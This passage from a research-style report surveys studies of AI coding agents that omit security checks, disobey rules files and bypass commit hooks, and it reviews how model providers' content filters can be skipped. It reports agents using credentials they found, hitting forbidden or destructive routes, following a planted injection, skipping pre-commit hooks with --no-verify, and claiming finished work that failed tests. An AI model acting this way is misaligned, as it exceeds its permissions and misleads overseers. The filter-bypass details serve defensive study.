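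DryRun's headline figure, that 26 of 30 pull requests (87%) contained at least one vulnerability, deserves less weight. It comes from scans by DryRun's own product. The company has an obvious interest in a high number, and it also argues that ordinary scanners miss this kind of flaw. The scans found 143 issues, but the final totals for the six codebases add up to 53, so either the agents fixed many of them or the scans counted some more than once. Help Net Security describes both applications as built from scratch, but the allergy application had nine issues before the agents started, and Codex's version finished with eight. The report's findings on whether functions were connected are easier to believe, because that is simpler to determine than how many "issues" a codebase has.

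SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* describes a similar gap found by another company. Xint, an automated penetration-testing service, found 434 exploitable flaws in AI-generated and AI-modified applications. Missing rate limits and other protections against overload were the most common, at 93, with authorisation flaws close behind at 88. The article doesn't distinguish limiters the agents never wrote from those they wrote but never connected. Flaws that let one user reach another's data accounted for 11% of those found in the small new applications and 28% in a large existing one. Xint concludes that agents lose track of permissions as an application grows. That would fit incomplete change propagation, but one large application isn't enough to establish it.

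A check can run every time and still enforce the wrong rule. In The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath*, the security firm Sygnia describes a financial company's application, built largely with Claude, that had expiring access tokens, rate limits and audit logs. But the application issued a token to anyone who supplied an applicant's identifier, which let them read that applicant's Social Security number. The check ran but applied a bad rule, as the permission check did at Railway. Sygnia hasn't named the client, and it launched a related commercial service on the same day.

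### Benchmarks of secure code

Audit results for finished applications depend on both the agent's ability and what the owner asked for. Benchmarks remove the second factor by giving every agent the same tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026), one of the most recent, took 150 known vulnerabilities from real software. It removed the code around each one and asked agents to rewrite it from a specification that described only what the code should do. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agent had to fill in a function, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and tried to attack it.

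The agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. Success depended heavily on the kind of protection. Together, the six agents wrote secure, working code on 34.3% of memory safety tasks, where the protection is usually a test beside the operation, such as checking that a position lies inside a list. They did so on 18.3% of access control tasks and 0.7% of tasks about withholding sensitive data.

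Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the information an agent has. A careful programmer includes a bounds check as part of writing the function well, but who may read a record is a policy, and the specification never stated it. This explanation seems right, but it also means the lowest scores are a little unfair, because no programmer could have known some of these policies without asking. In practice a person often can ask, but Wu and colleagues had switched off the tools that would have let the agents do so.

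Security experts also read 20 failures from each model. GLM-5.3 tended to declare checks and never call them, like DryRun's rate limiters. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

Scores also rose when Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol went from about 25% to 46.2%, two other models gained more than 15 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Even the best-scoring model failed to produce secure, working code for more than half the tasks.

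Three of the six agents did worst when rewriting whole files, and none did better at filling in a function than at rebuilding a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suspect that existing code leads agents to recreate the flaw that used to be there. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents pairs of identical tasks in real C and C++ projects. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere contained a safety check, and in the other that check was missing or weaker. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in the second version.

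The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues asked agents to write a new web application in a repository that already held other, unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% on average, compared with having no existing applications, while secure ones raised it. Telling the agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and telling them to follow the existing style increased it.

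Like developers who copy each other's code, agents tend to repeat the code already in a project, whether or not it includes the check. The company with the chat page might therefore do more for its next tool by fixing the summary tool than by writing another page of documentation, because the summary tool is the example an agent would find.

When Sun and colleagues showed agents their own vulnerable code and asked them to look for bugs, the agents found the flaw 69.9% of the time. By contrast, Deng and colleagues' self-check prompt only cut failures from 54 to 50. The studies used different tasks and models, but they also asked for the check at different times. Sun and colleagues asked separately, after the agent had finished, while Deng and colleagues included the self-check in the request to build a feature. If the timing explains the difference, a separate review is much more effective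 than a reminder in the original request.

### Comparing agents with people

Deng and colleagues' audit had no human control group, so a figure like 91% doesn't establish that agents are worse than human developers. The result also depends on more than the agents' skill. The median application took about eight days from first commit to last, and many of the owners may not have been able to review the code at all. A professional team using the same agent might have caught many of the flaws, while amateurs often couldn't have built an application without an agent.

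The benchmark by Wu and colleagues has no human score either. Its tasks come from vulnerabilities in existing software, and Wu and colleagues chose them so that the original code always fails the security tests and the repaired code always passes. Those results therefore can't serve as a human score. A human baseline would need new programmers to attempt the same tasks without knowing about the flaw.

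Three studies from 2026 compare agents with people, and they disagree. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked at GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, with a human sample from repositories where agents also worked. A suspicious security pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Among agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people, and a longer change has more room for a bad pattern. Owners also chose what to delegate, so agents and people didn't get the same work.

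Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SWE-chat*, using sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when they shared the work with an agent.

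The fourfold gap may be partly due to how Baumann and colleagues counted lines. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human rate, so vibe-coded commits can have supplied at most about 6% of the lines, even though vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must have been very large. If some of those lines were data or tool-generated files, they would have added few findings and made people look more careful than they were.

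The largest comparison by number of samples is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, in which Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions and had AI models write each one again from its description. The AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but in C the human versions had more high-severity flaws. This is the fairest of the three comparisons in one respect, because people and models wrote the same functions. However, the human code came from working projects, where somebody may have reviewed and repaired it over the years, while the AI code was a first draft from models that are now old. The samples are also single functions, so we can't tell from them whether the rest of a program ever calls its checks.

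We can learn little about missing checks from these results, because all three studies counted bad patterns that were present in the code. Kraishan's list covers eight kinds of flaw, such as passwords in source code and weak encryption, but not missing authorisation, which would be very hard to add. *ABSENTIA* (2026) explains that each application has its own policy on who may do what, so a rule written for one doesn't carry over to the next. Its tool uses AI agents to map an application's routes to the code behind them and infer the intended policy from that. A pattern scanner would have found nothing wrong with any single line in the example of the 11 open handlers.

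No one has shown whether agents skip checks more or less often than people do. To test this properly, researchers could borrow the design of Sun and colleagues. They would put a check in a project, ask both agents and professional programmers to add the same route, and count how many of each group's routes run the check. The test would be expensive, mainly because the programmers would have to be paid.

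If agents write more code and people read less of it, more missing checks will reach users, even if agents omit checks at the same rate as the developers they replace. Over eight months, Baumann and colleagues saw vibe coding rise from under 20% of sessions to more than half.

### Whether agents add moderation to applications that call a model

None of these studies tested specifically whether an agent includes a content filter when it writes code that calls a language model, such as the summary tool. Often the code has to request the filter. In an example in OpenAI's developer documentation, the request names a moderation model in a separate field, and the response contains one verdict on the prompt and another on the answer. No published test appears to measure how often coding agents fill in that field, or call any other moderation service, without being told to.

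The other results suggest that coding agents will often leave out the moderation check. Moderation is a policy that the user may never state, and code works without it. The agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark did worst under those conditions. However, model providers' own examples are prominent in what agents learn from, and an agent that had seen many examples with the moderation field might include it without being asked.

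This would be easy to test. A researcher could put `generate` and `client.complete` in a small repository, ask an agent for a tool that summarises pasted text, and see which function it calls. Varying the other files would show how much the agent's choice depends on whether it sees the chat page, which uses the wrapper, or an older tool that doesn't. A written rule in the repository against calling `client.complete` directly might also change the result, although agents don't always obey such rules.

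## What coding agents do when a written rule is the only barrier

Developers usually put such a rule in a rules file, a text file of instructions for coding agents that is kept in the repository. Claude Code loads one named `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session, and several other agents load `AGENTS.md`. Some rules concern the code an agent writes, such as a ban on calling `client.complete`. Others concern the agent's own actions, such as sending requests, changing files and making commits. In those cases the agent is the caller, and if the rule is the only barrier, the safety check runs only if the agent follows the rule.

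Written rules may often be the only barrier. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, had a language model pick out 870 security rules, and asked whether Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce each rule without extra programming. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. For example, Claude Code can block a particular command, but none of its built-in controls can check whether a commit contains a password. Teams can write their own checks for the remaining rules, and Yan didn't measure how many had. But a developer who adds a rule to the file gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

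### A refused endpoint beside a forbidden one

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) is the most direct test of a written rule at a boundary. Dhuri preregistered the study, depositing the predictions and analysis code before the October 2026 run. The study compared having no rules file with having a 278-word rules file or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model worked on the main coding tasks. All but Gemini CLI also faced four boundaries, each built into five small repositories, which gave 15 runs per condition at each boundary. For these runs, Dhuri added one rule about the boundary to the rules file.

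Dhuri turned off the prompts that the vendors' tools use to ask a person for permission before acting, so the results don't show what those prompts would have stopped.

One boundary closely resembles a check that covers one entry point but not another. The approved endpoint of a mock service refused the agent's request, but the documentation also described a legacy route, marked "do not use", that would have completed the job. In some runs, the service was behind a gate, a filter outside the caller that blocks forbidden requests whatever the caller intends. The gate used a fixed list rather than a language model and logged every attempt.

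In 43 of the 45 runs, the agents never sent a request to the legacy route, and they usually stopped and reported the refusal. The documentation included the "do not use" note in all three conditions, so even the runs without a rules file tested a kind of written rule. Both exceptions were OpenCode runs. In one, the gate blocked the request. In the other, which had the neutral file and no gate, the service accepted it. OpenCode described that request as a check and said it had not used the route for the job itself.

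Two other boundaries also involved network requests. At one, the task's token didn't work, a more powerful token was in a file the task didn't need, and the documentation described a destructive administrative route. At the other, text the agent had to read included an instruction to send its token to an extra endpoint. The table counts the runs in which an agent sent at least one forbidden request.

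| Boundary | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy route marked "do not use" | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive route | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

With the gate in place, agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, six by OpenCode and one by Codex CLI. The service itself refused the three on the destructive route. Claude Code sent no forbidden requests in any condition. Dhuri can't say whether OpenCode's results are due to the tool or to the DeepSeek model it used.

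(The fourth boundary was a document recommending an invented software package that the job didn't need. It had no gate in any condition, and an agent added the package in one of 45 runs.)

### The comparison that a script error removed

Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions at the three network boundaries both with and without the gate. By mistake, the run script launched them only with the gate, and Dhuri noticed on 12 November, more than two weeks after the run. The gate blocked every forbidden request, so no agent could cross in either condition. The study therefore can't show whether the rules file changes how often agents get through when nothing else stops them, which was the main question the boundaries were built to answer.

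Attempts are a partial substitute because a gate shouldn't affect an agent's first forbidden request unless the agent already knows the gate is there. The agent in one OpenCode run may have known, because it had listed the machine's running processes before its attempt. But the difference between three attempts with no file and two with the rules file is far too small to interpret. If the rules file really halved the rate from three in 45, a study would need roughly 670 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The neutral file contained no relevant rule, so agents should have behaved much as they did with no file, yet they sent forbidden requests in seven runs instead of three, which gives some idea of the noise.

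The difference between 5 in 90 and 7 in 45 also doesn't show that the gate deterred agents from trying. The two groups had different files, and in six of the gated runs the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it.

One comparison is still valid despite the error. In the runs with the destructive route, OpenCode, like the PocketOS agent, used a powerful token it had found in a file. It did so in all five runs without a rules file and in four of five with the neutral file. Dhuri's rules file prohibited the agent from using any credential it had not been given for the task. With that file, the found token reached the service in none of the five runs, though in one of them OpenCode sent an administrator's token to the destructive route and the gate blocked it. The no-file and rules-file runs had the same gate, which let ordinary requests through, so the gate alone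 can't explain the difference.

Each condition had only five runs, and Dhuri recorded many secondary measures, any of which might have changed by chance. But this result is the study's best hint that a written rule can change what an agent does at a boundary.

### What the rules file cost one agent

In the main tasks, agents added features to small web applications, and Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests written before the run. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the tests without a rules file, 67.7% with the rules file, and 100% with the neutral file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

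The cause was a rule about idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. An idempotent system charges a customer once even if the payment request arrives twice. The file required idempotency in any code handling requests "that can be retried", such as payment calls, and required callers to supply a key identifying each request. Codex CLI applied the rule to routes that the task had not mentioned. The hidden tests never sent a key, so those routes rejected their requests.

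Two other lines in the file conflicted over the extra keys. Agents were supposed to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more, which was a reason to leave the keys out. But they were also supposed to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, which was a reason to include them. Dhuri had not planned this conflict and concedes that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. The hidden tests followed the looser reading because Dhuri's own solutions did.

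Codex CLI's own tests passed, but in 11 of its 36 steps under the rules file, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Those 11 steps came from only four repositories, each of which Codex CLI worked through once. In each repository, later steps inherited the mistake made in the first, so the results are closer to four independent failures than to 11. A clearer sentence in the rules file might have prevented them all.

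Still, Codex CLI's mistake was almost the reverse of skipping a check, because it added an unwanted check that would have refused legitimate callers. A team that keeps adding strict rules to its file for more protection risks the same result. Dhuri's main tasks also gave the file no opportunity to help, since all 31 possible bugs that the automatic checkers flagged across all conditions were false alarms. The study is therefore better evidence that a rules file can do harm than that it doesn't help.

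### Rules files in ordinary projects

Dhuri wrote both the rules and the repositories. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead studied rules that developers wrote for real projects. It matched versions of rules files on GitHub with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made while those versions were in force.

A language model extracted the instructions and kept 6,552 that were explicit, concrete, and checkable from the changed files. For each, another model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of test examples. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it got at least two examples right and another script largely agreed with it. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, 2,053 of which applied to at least one commit.

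On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. But they followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none, leaving only 8.3% in between. This split is partly due to small samples, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and about a quarter had just one. Among instructions with at least five, though, agents still followed 86.2% either in every relevant commit or in none.

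The scripts may explain some of the split too. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rules file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A script with this mistake would fail nearly every commit, so its results would look just like those of an agent that never obeyed. Many other scripts reported success unless they found a violation, so they could make an agent look perfectly obedient when the rule had rarely applied.

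Voria and colleagues also did not compare results with and without the instruction. If a rules file asks for a naming style that an agent would use anyway, the agent still counts as following the rule. The 59.8% therefore measures how often the code agreed with the file, and the file's influence could be much smaller.

The differences in compliance between kinds of rule are mostly too uncertain to use. Compliance with security instructions averaged 58.6%, but only 18 such instructions reached the final stage. Compliance with instructions about the development process, such as how to format a commit message, averaged 34.0%, but the gap between these and other categories was no longer statistically significant when more commits were required per instruction. Copilot's compliance rate remained significantly higher than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%), although the two agents' files contained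 different instructions.

More importantly for skipped checks, the study left out instructions that leave no evidence in the changed files, such as "Run the linter before committing." (A linter is a program that looks for likely mistakes in code.) A rule against skipping a commit hook has the same problem, because a skipped hook leaves little evidence.

### Developers' reports of skipped commit hooks

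The evidence for commit hooks is mostly anecdotal. Several developers have complained that coding agents use Git's option to skip pre-commit hooks. People rarely post about hooks that run as intended, so the number of complaints doesn't show how often agents skip them.

In Richardson (2025), *Claude Code*, a software architect describes a pre-commit hook that ran all the tests and blocked any commit with disabled tests. Claude Code regularly used Git's option to skip it. In one message that Richardson quotes, the agent considered whether to "disable the pre-commit hook for now or fix the failing test". Another time it set out to remove the test files that the hook had flagged, which would have let the hook run without finding a problem. Richardson doesn't mention a written rule against any of this, so the post isn't evidence that the agent disobeyed one.

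Stavre Spasov did write a ban on skipping commit hooks. In the undated post *The Claude Code hook that ended --no-verify commits forever*, Spasov reports that it worked "about 80% of the time". This appears to be an impression, because the post gives no count. If the 80% refers to all commits, the ban may have worked less often when it was needed, because an agent has little reason to skip a hook that passes. For example, if the hook would have failed on 25% of commits and the agent skipped it on 20%, all of them among that 25%, the ban would have failed in 80% of the cases where it was needed.

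*How to stop AI agents from bypassing pre-commit hooks*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, reports a worse case second-hand. It cites issue 40117 in Claude Code's public tracker, which describes the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, skipping hooks on six commits in a row. The user had both a written instruction and deny rules, which are Claude Code settings that block particular commands. The issue was closed as "not planned". The handbook also explains that deny rules of this type miss some forms of a command, so the blocks may not have matched, but that would not explain why the agent failed to follow the written instruction.

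The blog post *how to make claude code follow hook instructions* lists several issue titles from other users, including "Instructions are read but not followed". A title like this is the user's diagnosis, which may be right, but users can't usually see everything the model received.

In some reports, even an agent trying to follow the rule would have skipped the hook, so rewording the rule would not have helped. *Cloud agent skipping custom git hooks*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, explains that Cursor's cloud service changed the Git setting for where hooks are stored, which could cause Git to ignore the project's own hooks. *Forcing Claude Code to Reliably Pass Lint with Lefthook* describes an integration called Claude Code Action that creates its commits through GitHub's API, so those commits never trigger the hooks on a developer's machine.

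### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

When the agent does choose, it may break a rule because it never read the rule, misread it, put the task ahead of it, or followed a conflicting rule instead. These causes can look identical to an observer, but they need different fixes.

Of the reasons agents break written rules, failure to read them is the easiest to establish. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Some projects banned AI contributions, and others required contributors to disclose the use of AI or run certain checks. When the relevant rule was outside the files that load automatically, agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs. There were 248 violations in those 347 runs, and in 242 of them the agent never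 opened the file. The obvious fix is to move the rule to a file that the agent always loads.

To confirm this explanation, an investigator needs the full text that the model received, not just a log of opened files. Claude Code loads its rules file without recording a separate step, so Dhuri could count only the times it opened the file again. Dhuri's software for reading Codex CLI's logs marked the rules file as read even in runs where there was no file.

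If the rule was in that text and the agent still broke it, the agent may have put the task ahead of the rule. Yang and colleagues copied the exact rule into a file that every agent loaded. For the rules that required checks before submission, this made almost no difference to GPT-5.3-Codex, which complied in 1 of 25 runs without the quotation and 2 of 26 with it. They then sent it one message naming the rule it had broken, and it ran the checks in all 27 runs where it got the message. The model was able to follow the rule and evidently understood it, but rarely acted on it without a direct request.

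An agent's own messages can support this explanation. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode tried the destructive route seven times and was blocked each time, then mentioned in its final message that the rules file required a second person's confirmation, which it did not have. The message shows that OpenCode knew the rule by the end, but not how the rule influenced it before the first attempt. An agent that never mentions a rule may also have taken it into account. A better test is to repeat the rule in the request and run the task again several times. If the violations stop, the agent had probably understood the rule but given it too little weight.

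An agent that misreads a rule leaves a different record, in which it describes the rule and presents its actions as compliant. In some messages, Codex CLI wrote that it had added extra keys "per repository rules". Rewording the rule can test for a misreading. If Dhuri's file had listed the exact routes that needed a key and Codex CLI had stopped adding keys elsewhere, the original wording would have been at fault.

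The same behaviour could equally result from a conflict between rules, which is how Dhuri describes it. One test would be to delete the line about doing exactly what the task asks, then restore it and delete the line about strict readings. If Codex CLI added the keys whenever the strict-reading line was present and never when it was absent, that line would be causing the behaviour. Its final messages don't settle the question, because they mention the added requirement but not that it went beyond the task.

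The bans on AI contributions are harder to classify. No agent declined to contribute without prompting. GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs when a file it had loaded quoted the ban, and the other three models never did. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will follow a rule that adds a step to their work but resist one that requires them to abandon it. However, the user had asked for a fix that the project had forbidden, so an agent that followed the user's request had not necessarily misunderstood anything.

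But the conflict can't explain everything. Yang and colleagues followed up by quoting the ban and asking the agent to withdraw its contribution, so the latest request now agreed with the project's rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 runs, the best result of the four models, and GPT-5.5 never did. The agents seem to have given the finished work more weight than either the request or the rule. Newer models have since come out and might behave differently.

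When two written sources conflict, telling the agent which one takes precedence may be enough. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu on rules files that no longer matched the project's code. Claude Code and Codex CLI usually followed the outdated file, and their choices agreed with the code only 4.2% of the time. After Xu and Wu added one sentence saying which source to follow, agreement rose to 91.4%.

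## Content filters at model providers, interface by interface

A company that can't rely on its developers or their agents to call `generate` can ask its model provider to run the filter instead. Every prompt reaches the provider's servers, so the provider could screen them all. But most providers leave at least part of the decision to screen to the customer, and two interfaces to the same model can treat the same prompt differently.

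Providers also train their models to refuse some requests, so an unfiltered prompt doesn't always get a harmful answer. A content filter is a separate program that classifies the prompt, the answer or both.

### Four ways for a filter to reach a request

A provider can offer the filter as a separate service, which the developer calls before or after calling the model. It can let the developer name a filter in each request. It can switch a filter on by default and let the customer make it less strict. The provider or an administrator at the customer's organisation can also impose a filter on all traffic.

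Suppose a user pastes a forbidden request into the summary tool. Under each arrangement, the second developer would need to have written something like this for the filter to run:

```
# Separate service: ask for a verdict, then act on it
if not moderation.check(user_text).flagged:
    reply = client.complete("Summarise: " + user_text)

# Named filter: the request carries the filter's name
reply = client.complete("Summarise: " + user_text, filter="company-filter")

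# Default filter or imposed filter: nothing to add
reply = client.complete("Summarise: " + user_text)
```

The last line is what the developer actually wrote, so the forbidden request reaches the model unscreened if the provider offers a separate service or a named filter. A default or imposed filter would screen the request first.

A separate service can fail in the most ways, because the developer can forget to call it, ignore its verdict, or check the pasted text but not the answer. With a named filter, the developer doesn't have to put two calls in the right order, but leaving out the name usually causes no error. A default filter fails if somebody has made it less strict, perhaps for another application that shares the same settings. An imposed filter fails only where "all traffic" doesn't include everything, and such gaps are more common than the phrase suggests.

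### OpenAI's moderation scores

Developers can use OpenAI's free, separate moderation service or add a field to their request to get moderation scores with the model's answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores in the response as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". The model generates its answer as usual, and the developer's code has to read the scores and decide whether to show the answer.

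A developer could therefore add the field, never read the result, and believe the application was moderated. OpenAI's classifier would run on every request, but even a perfect classifier would not change what users saw. So by the test used for the summary tool, the application has still skipped the check.

Streaming makes the scores harder to use. Many chat applications show an answer word by word as the model produces it, but the scores arrive only when the full answer is ready. The developer must either hold the text back, which makes the application feel slow, or show it before the scores arrive. If a moderation step fails, the response contains an error instead of scores. OpenAI's sample programs stop when this happens, but a program that checked only for a positive flag could allow the content as if it had passed.

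Some categories work only for text. If an application sends an image by itself, the model returns a score of 0 for those categories, which include sexual content involving minors. A harmless image might also score 0. Another field lists the types of input each score covers, so a developer who checks it can tell whether an image passed or was never assessed in that category.

OpenAI also imposes some checks itself. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI may block a user whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky. It recognises users by a "safety identifier", a label that the developer sends with each request. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to certain models. If the developer has supplied identifiers, the withdrawal may affect only one user. If not, it may affect the developer's whole organisation. (These terms apply to organisations without a zero-data-retention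 arrangement.)

The caller supplies the identifier, which was also the weakness of Android's fingerprint service. A blocked user who opens a new account with the application may get a new identifier, and OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. But the penalty for sending no identifiers is well chosen, because a developer who sends none is still subject to the check and has more to lose when one user misbehaves.

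These blocks respond to activity in a few dangerous subjects. They don't replace a filter for harassment or self-harm, which remains the developer's job.

Anthropic also imposes a filter. Since the release of Claude 4 in 2025, its API has been able to cut off an answer when a classifier detects a likely policy violation, and it returns "refusal" as the stop reason.

### Microsoft's default filter

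Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's default safety policies filter content for all of these models except Whisper, which transcribes speech, and customers can configure every policy.

Customers can adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts. For larger changes, they must get Microsoft's approval by submitting its application form for modified filters. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* explains that approved customers can turn filtering partly or fully off, or choose "annotate only", so that the filter reports what it finds but blocks nothing.

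Developers with unusual needs must do extra work to complete the form, whereas in Hugging Face's Diffusers library they only need to set `safety_checker=None`. Requiring the form moves complete removal of the filter from the scale's off-switch step to its credential step.

Developers can still skip the filter by accident. Customers attach filter settings to a deployment, which is a named copy of a model set up for their applications. A company with approval might run one deployment unfiltered for its fraud investigators and another with the default filter for everyone else. If the second developer copied the investigators' deployment name into the summary tool, the tool's users would lose the filter without anyone changing a filter setting.

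### Refusing requests without a guardrail on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. Bedrock's filters are called guardrails. Originally, a developer had to name a guardrail in each request or call a separate service, ApplyGuardrail, and either step was easy to forget.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) announced a new condition for permission policies, the rules that determine which requests each user or program may make. Administrators can use this condition to make Bedrock reject any model call that doesn't name a particular guardrail.

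As a result, if the summary tool's developer leaves out the guardrail, they get an "access denied" error the first time they run the tool. Unlike most missing checks, this one breaks the program before any user sees it, and the easiest fix is to add the guardrail.

The protection depends on every relevant policy containing the condition. Datadog, a monitoring software company, has an automated rule that looks for policies without it, because otherwise "callers can bypass Bedrock Guardrails at runtime" (Datadog, *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*).

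*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) is fairly open about the remaining gaps. One involves input tags, which let a caller mark the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should examine. Tags save money when a prompt contains long instructions that the company wrote itself. But a caller can also leave a forbidden passage outside the tags, and the guardrail won't examine it. The policy still allows the request, because the request names the right guardrail. The guardrail does examine the model's whole answer.

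The other gap came from Amazon's own services. Bedrock Agents, for example, makes several model calls on a customer's behalf, and some of them don't include the guardrail. Under a policy that requires the guardrail, Bedrock refuses those calls and the agent stops working. AWS recommends separate roles (sets of permissions that a user or program can take on) for direct model calls and for these services, with the guardrail required only for the first. Because the second role must allow calls without the guardrail, anyone who can take it on may be able to call the model directly and unfiltered, unless the administrator restricts the role in some other way.

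AWS also gives sample policies that accept a guardrail's draft version, which, unlike a numbered version, can change. Anyone allowed to edit the draft could presumably remove most of its filters, and every request would still satisfy the policy.

### Imposing a guardrail on a whole organisation

The permission policy requires developers to name the guardrail, but in April 2026 AWS released a feature that doesn't. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how an administrator can choose one guardrail that Bedrock adds to model calls from every account in the organisation. If an account or a single request also specifies a guardrail, Bedrock runs them all and applies the strictest result.

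The summary tool would then be filtered as written. Administrators can still leave gaps, because they can exclude particular models and have to set up the guardrail in each region (a geographic group of data centres) where they want it. They also choose whether the guardrail checks everything ("Comprehensive") or only what callers have tagged ("Selective"). AWS calls "Comprehensive" the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on callers.

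AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), an earlier preview version of the instructions from January, tells administrators to set `input_tags` to "ignore" so that accounts can't bypass the guardrail. But the sample policy directly below sets it to "honor". An administrator who copied the sample would have imposed a guardrail on the whole organisation but left callers able to exempt their own prompts.

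Central control also makes mistakes more damaging. AWS warns that if the administrator mistypes the guardrail's identifier, every Bedrock call across the target organisation fails. This is safer for keeping unfiltered prompts away from the model, but it could take down a hospital's transcription tool along with the summary tool. An administrator would be wise to try the policy on one account first.

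### Bedrock's second endpoint

The April announcement describes a guardrail that applies to "every model invocation with Amazon Bedrock". But Bedrock accepts model calls at two addresses, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`, which use the same underlying engine. An August 2026 copy of AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* marks guardrails as supported on `bedrock-runtime` but not on `bedrock-mantle`. A copy of AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* from 27 November still lists guardrails among the features available only on `bedrock-runtime`.

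Developers might choose `bedrock-mantle` because it offers web search, long-running background tasks and some models that the other endpoint lacks, at the same price for the same model. They can move code written for OpenAI's API to either endpoint by changing only the address and the key. In July 2026, AWS's *Inference using Chat Completions API* recommended `bedrock-mantle`, the endpoint without guardrails, "whenever possible". By late August, AWS's endpoint comparison recommended `bedrock-runtime` for new applications.

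AWS's sample permission policies don't by themselves enforce guardrails on every endpoint. They place the guardrail condition on `bedrock:InvokeModel` and its streaming version, but calls to the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint need a separate permission, `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`. Anyone with that permission can call a model there without meeting the guardrail condition.

It is less clear what happens to `bedrock-mantle` calls when an administrator has imposed a guardrail on the whole organisation. Bedrock might refuse them, as the January instructions describe for embedding models, which don't support guardrails. Or it might let them through unfiltered, in which case "every model invocation" covers only one endpoint. An administrator can find out by sending `bedrock-mantle` a harmless phrase that the guardrail is set to block. Denying `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference` to everyone who doesn't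 need it is simpler still.

A developer who needs the second endpoint can check text with ApplyGuardrail before and after each call, but then the filter again runs only if someone remembers to call it.

AWS offered the same choice for agents in June 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a separate service that developers can call at any step of an agent's work. They choose the safeguards for each step and what to do with the scores. An agent may take dozens of steps to answer one request, so developers may have dozens of chances to forget the call. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes the alternative, a gateway outside the agent's code that runs the guardrails on the traffic passing through it and logs each decision. Developers can't forget a step this way, but the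 gateway can check only what the agent sends through it.

### Google Cloud's floor settings

Google Cloud's filter, Model Armor, also comes in two forms. Developers can name a template, a saved set of filter settings, in each request to a Gemini model. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a "floor setting" can instead cover all calls in a project to `generateContent`, the function for getting an answer from Gemini. A project is Google Cloud's container for the resources of one application or team.

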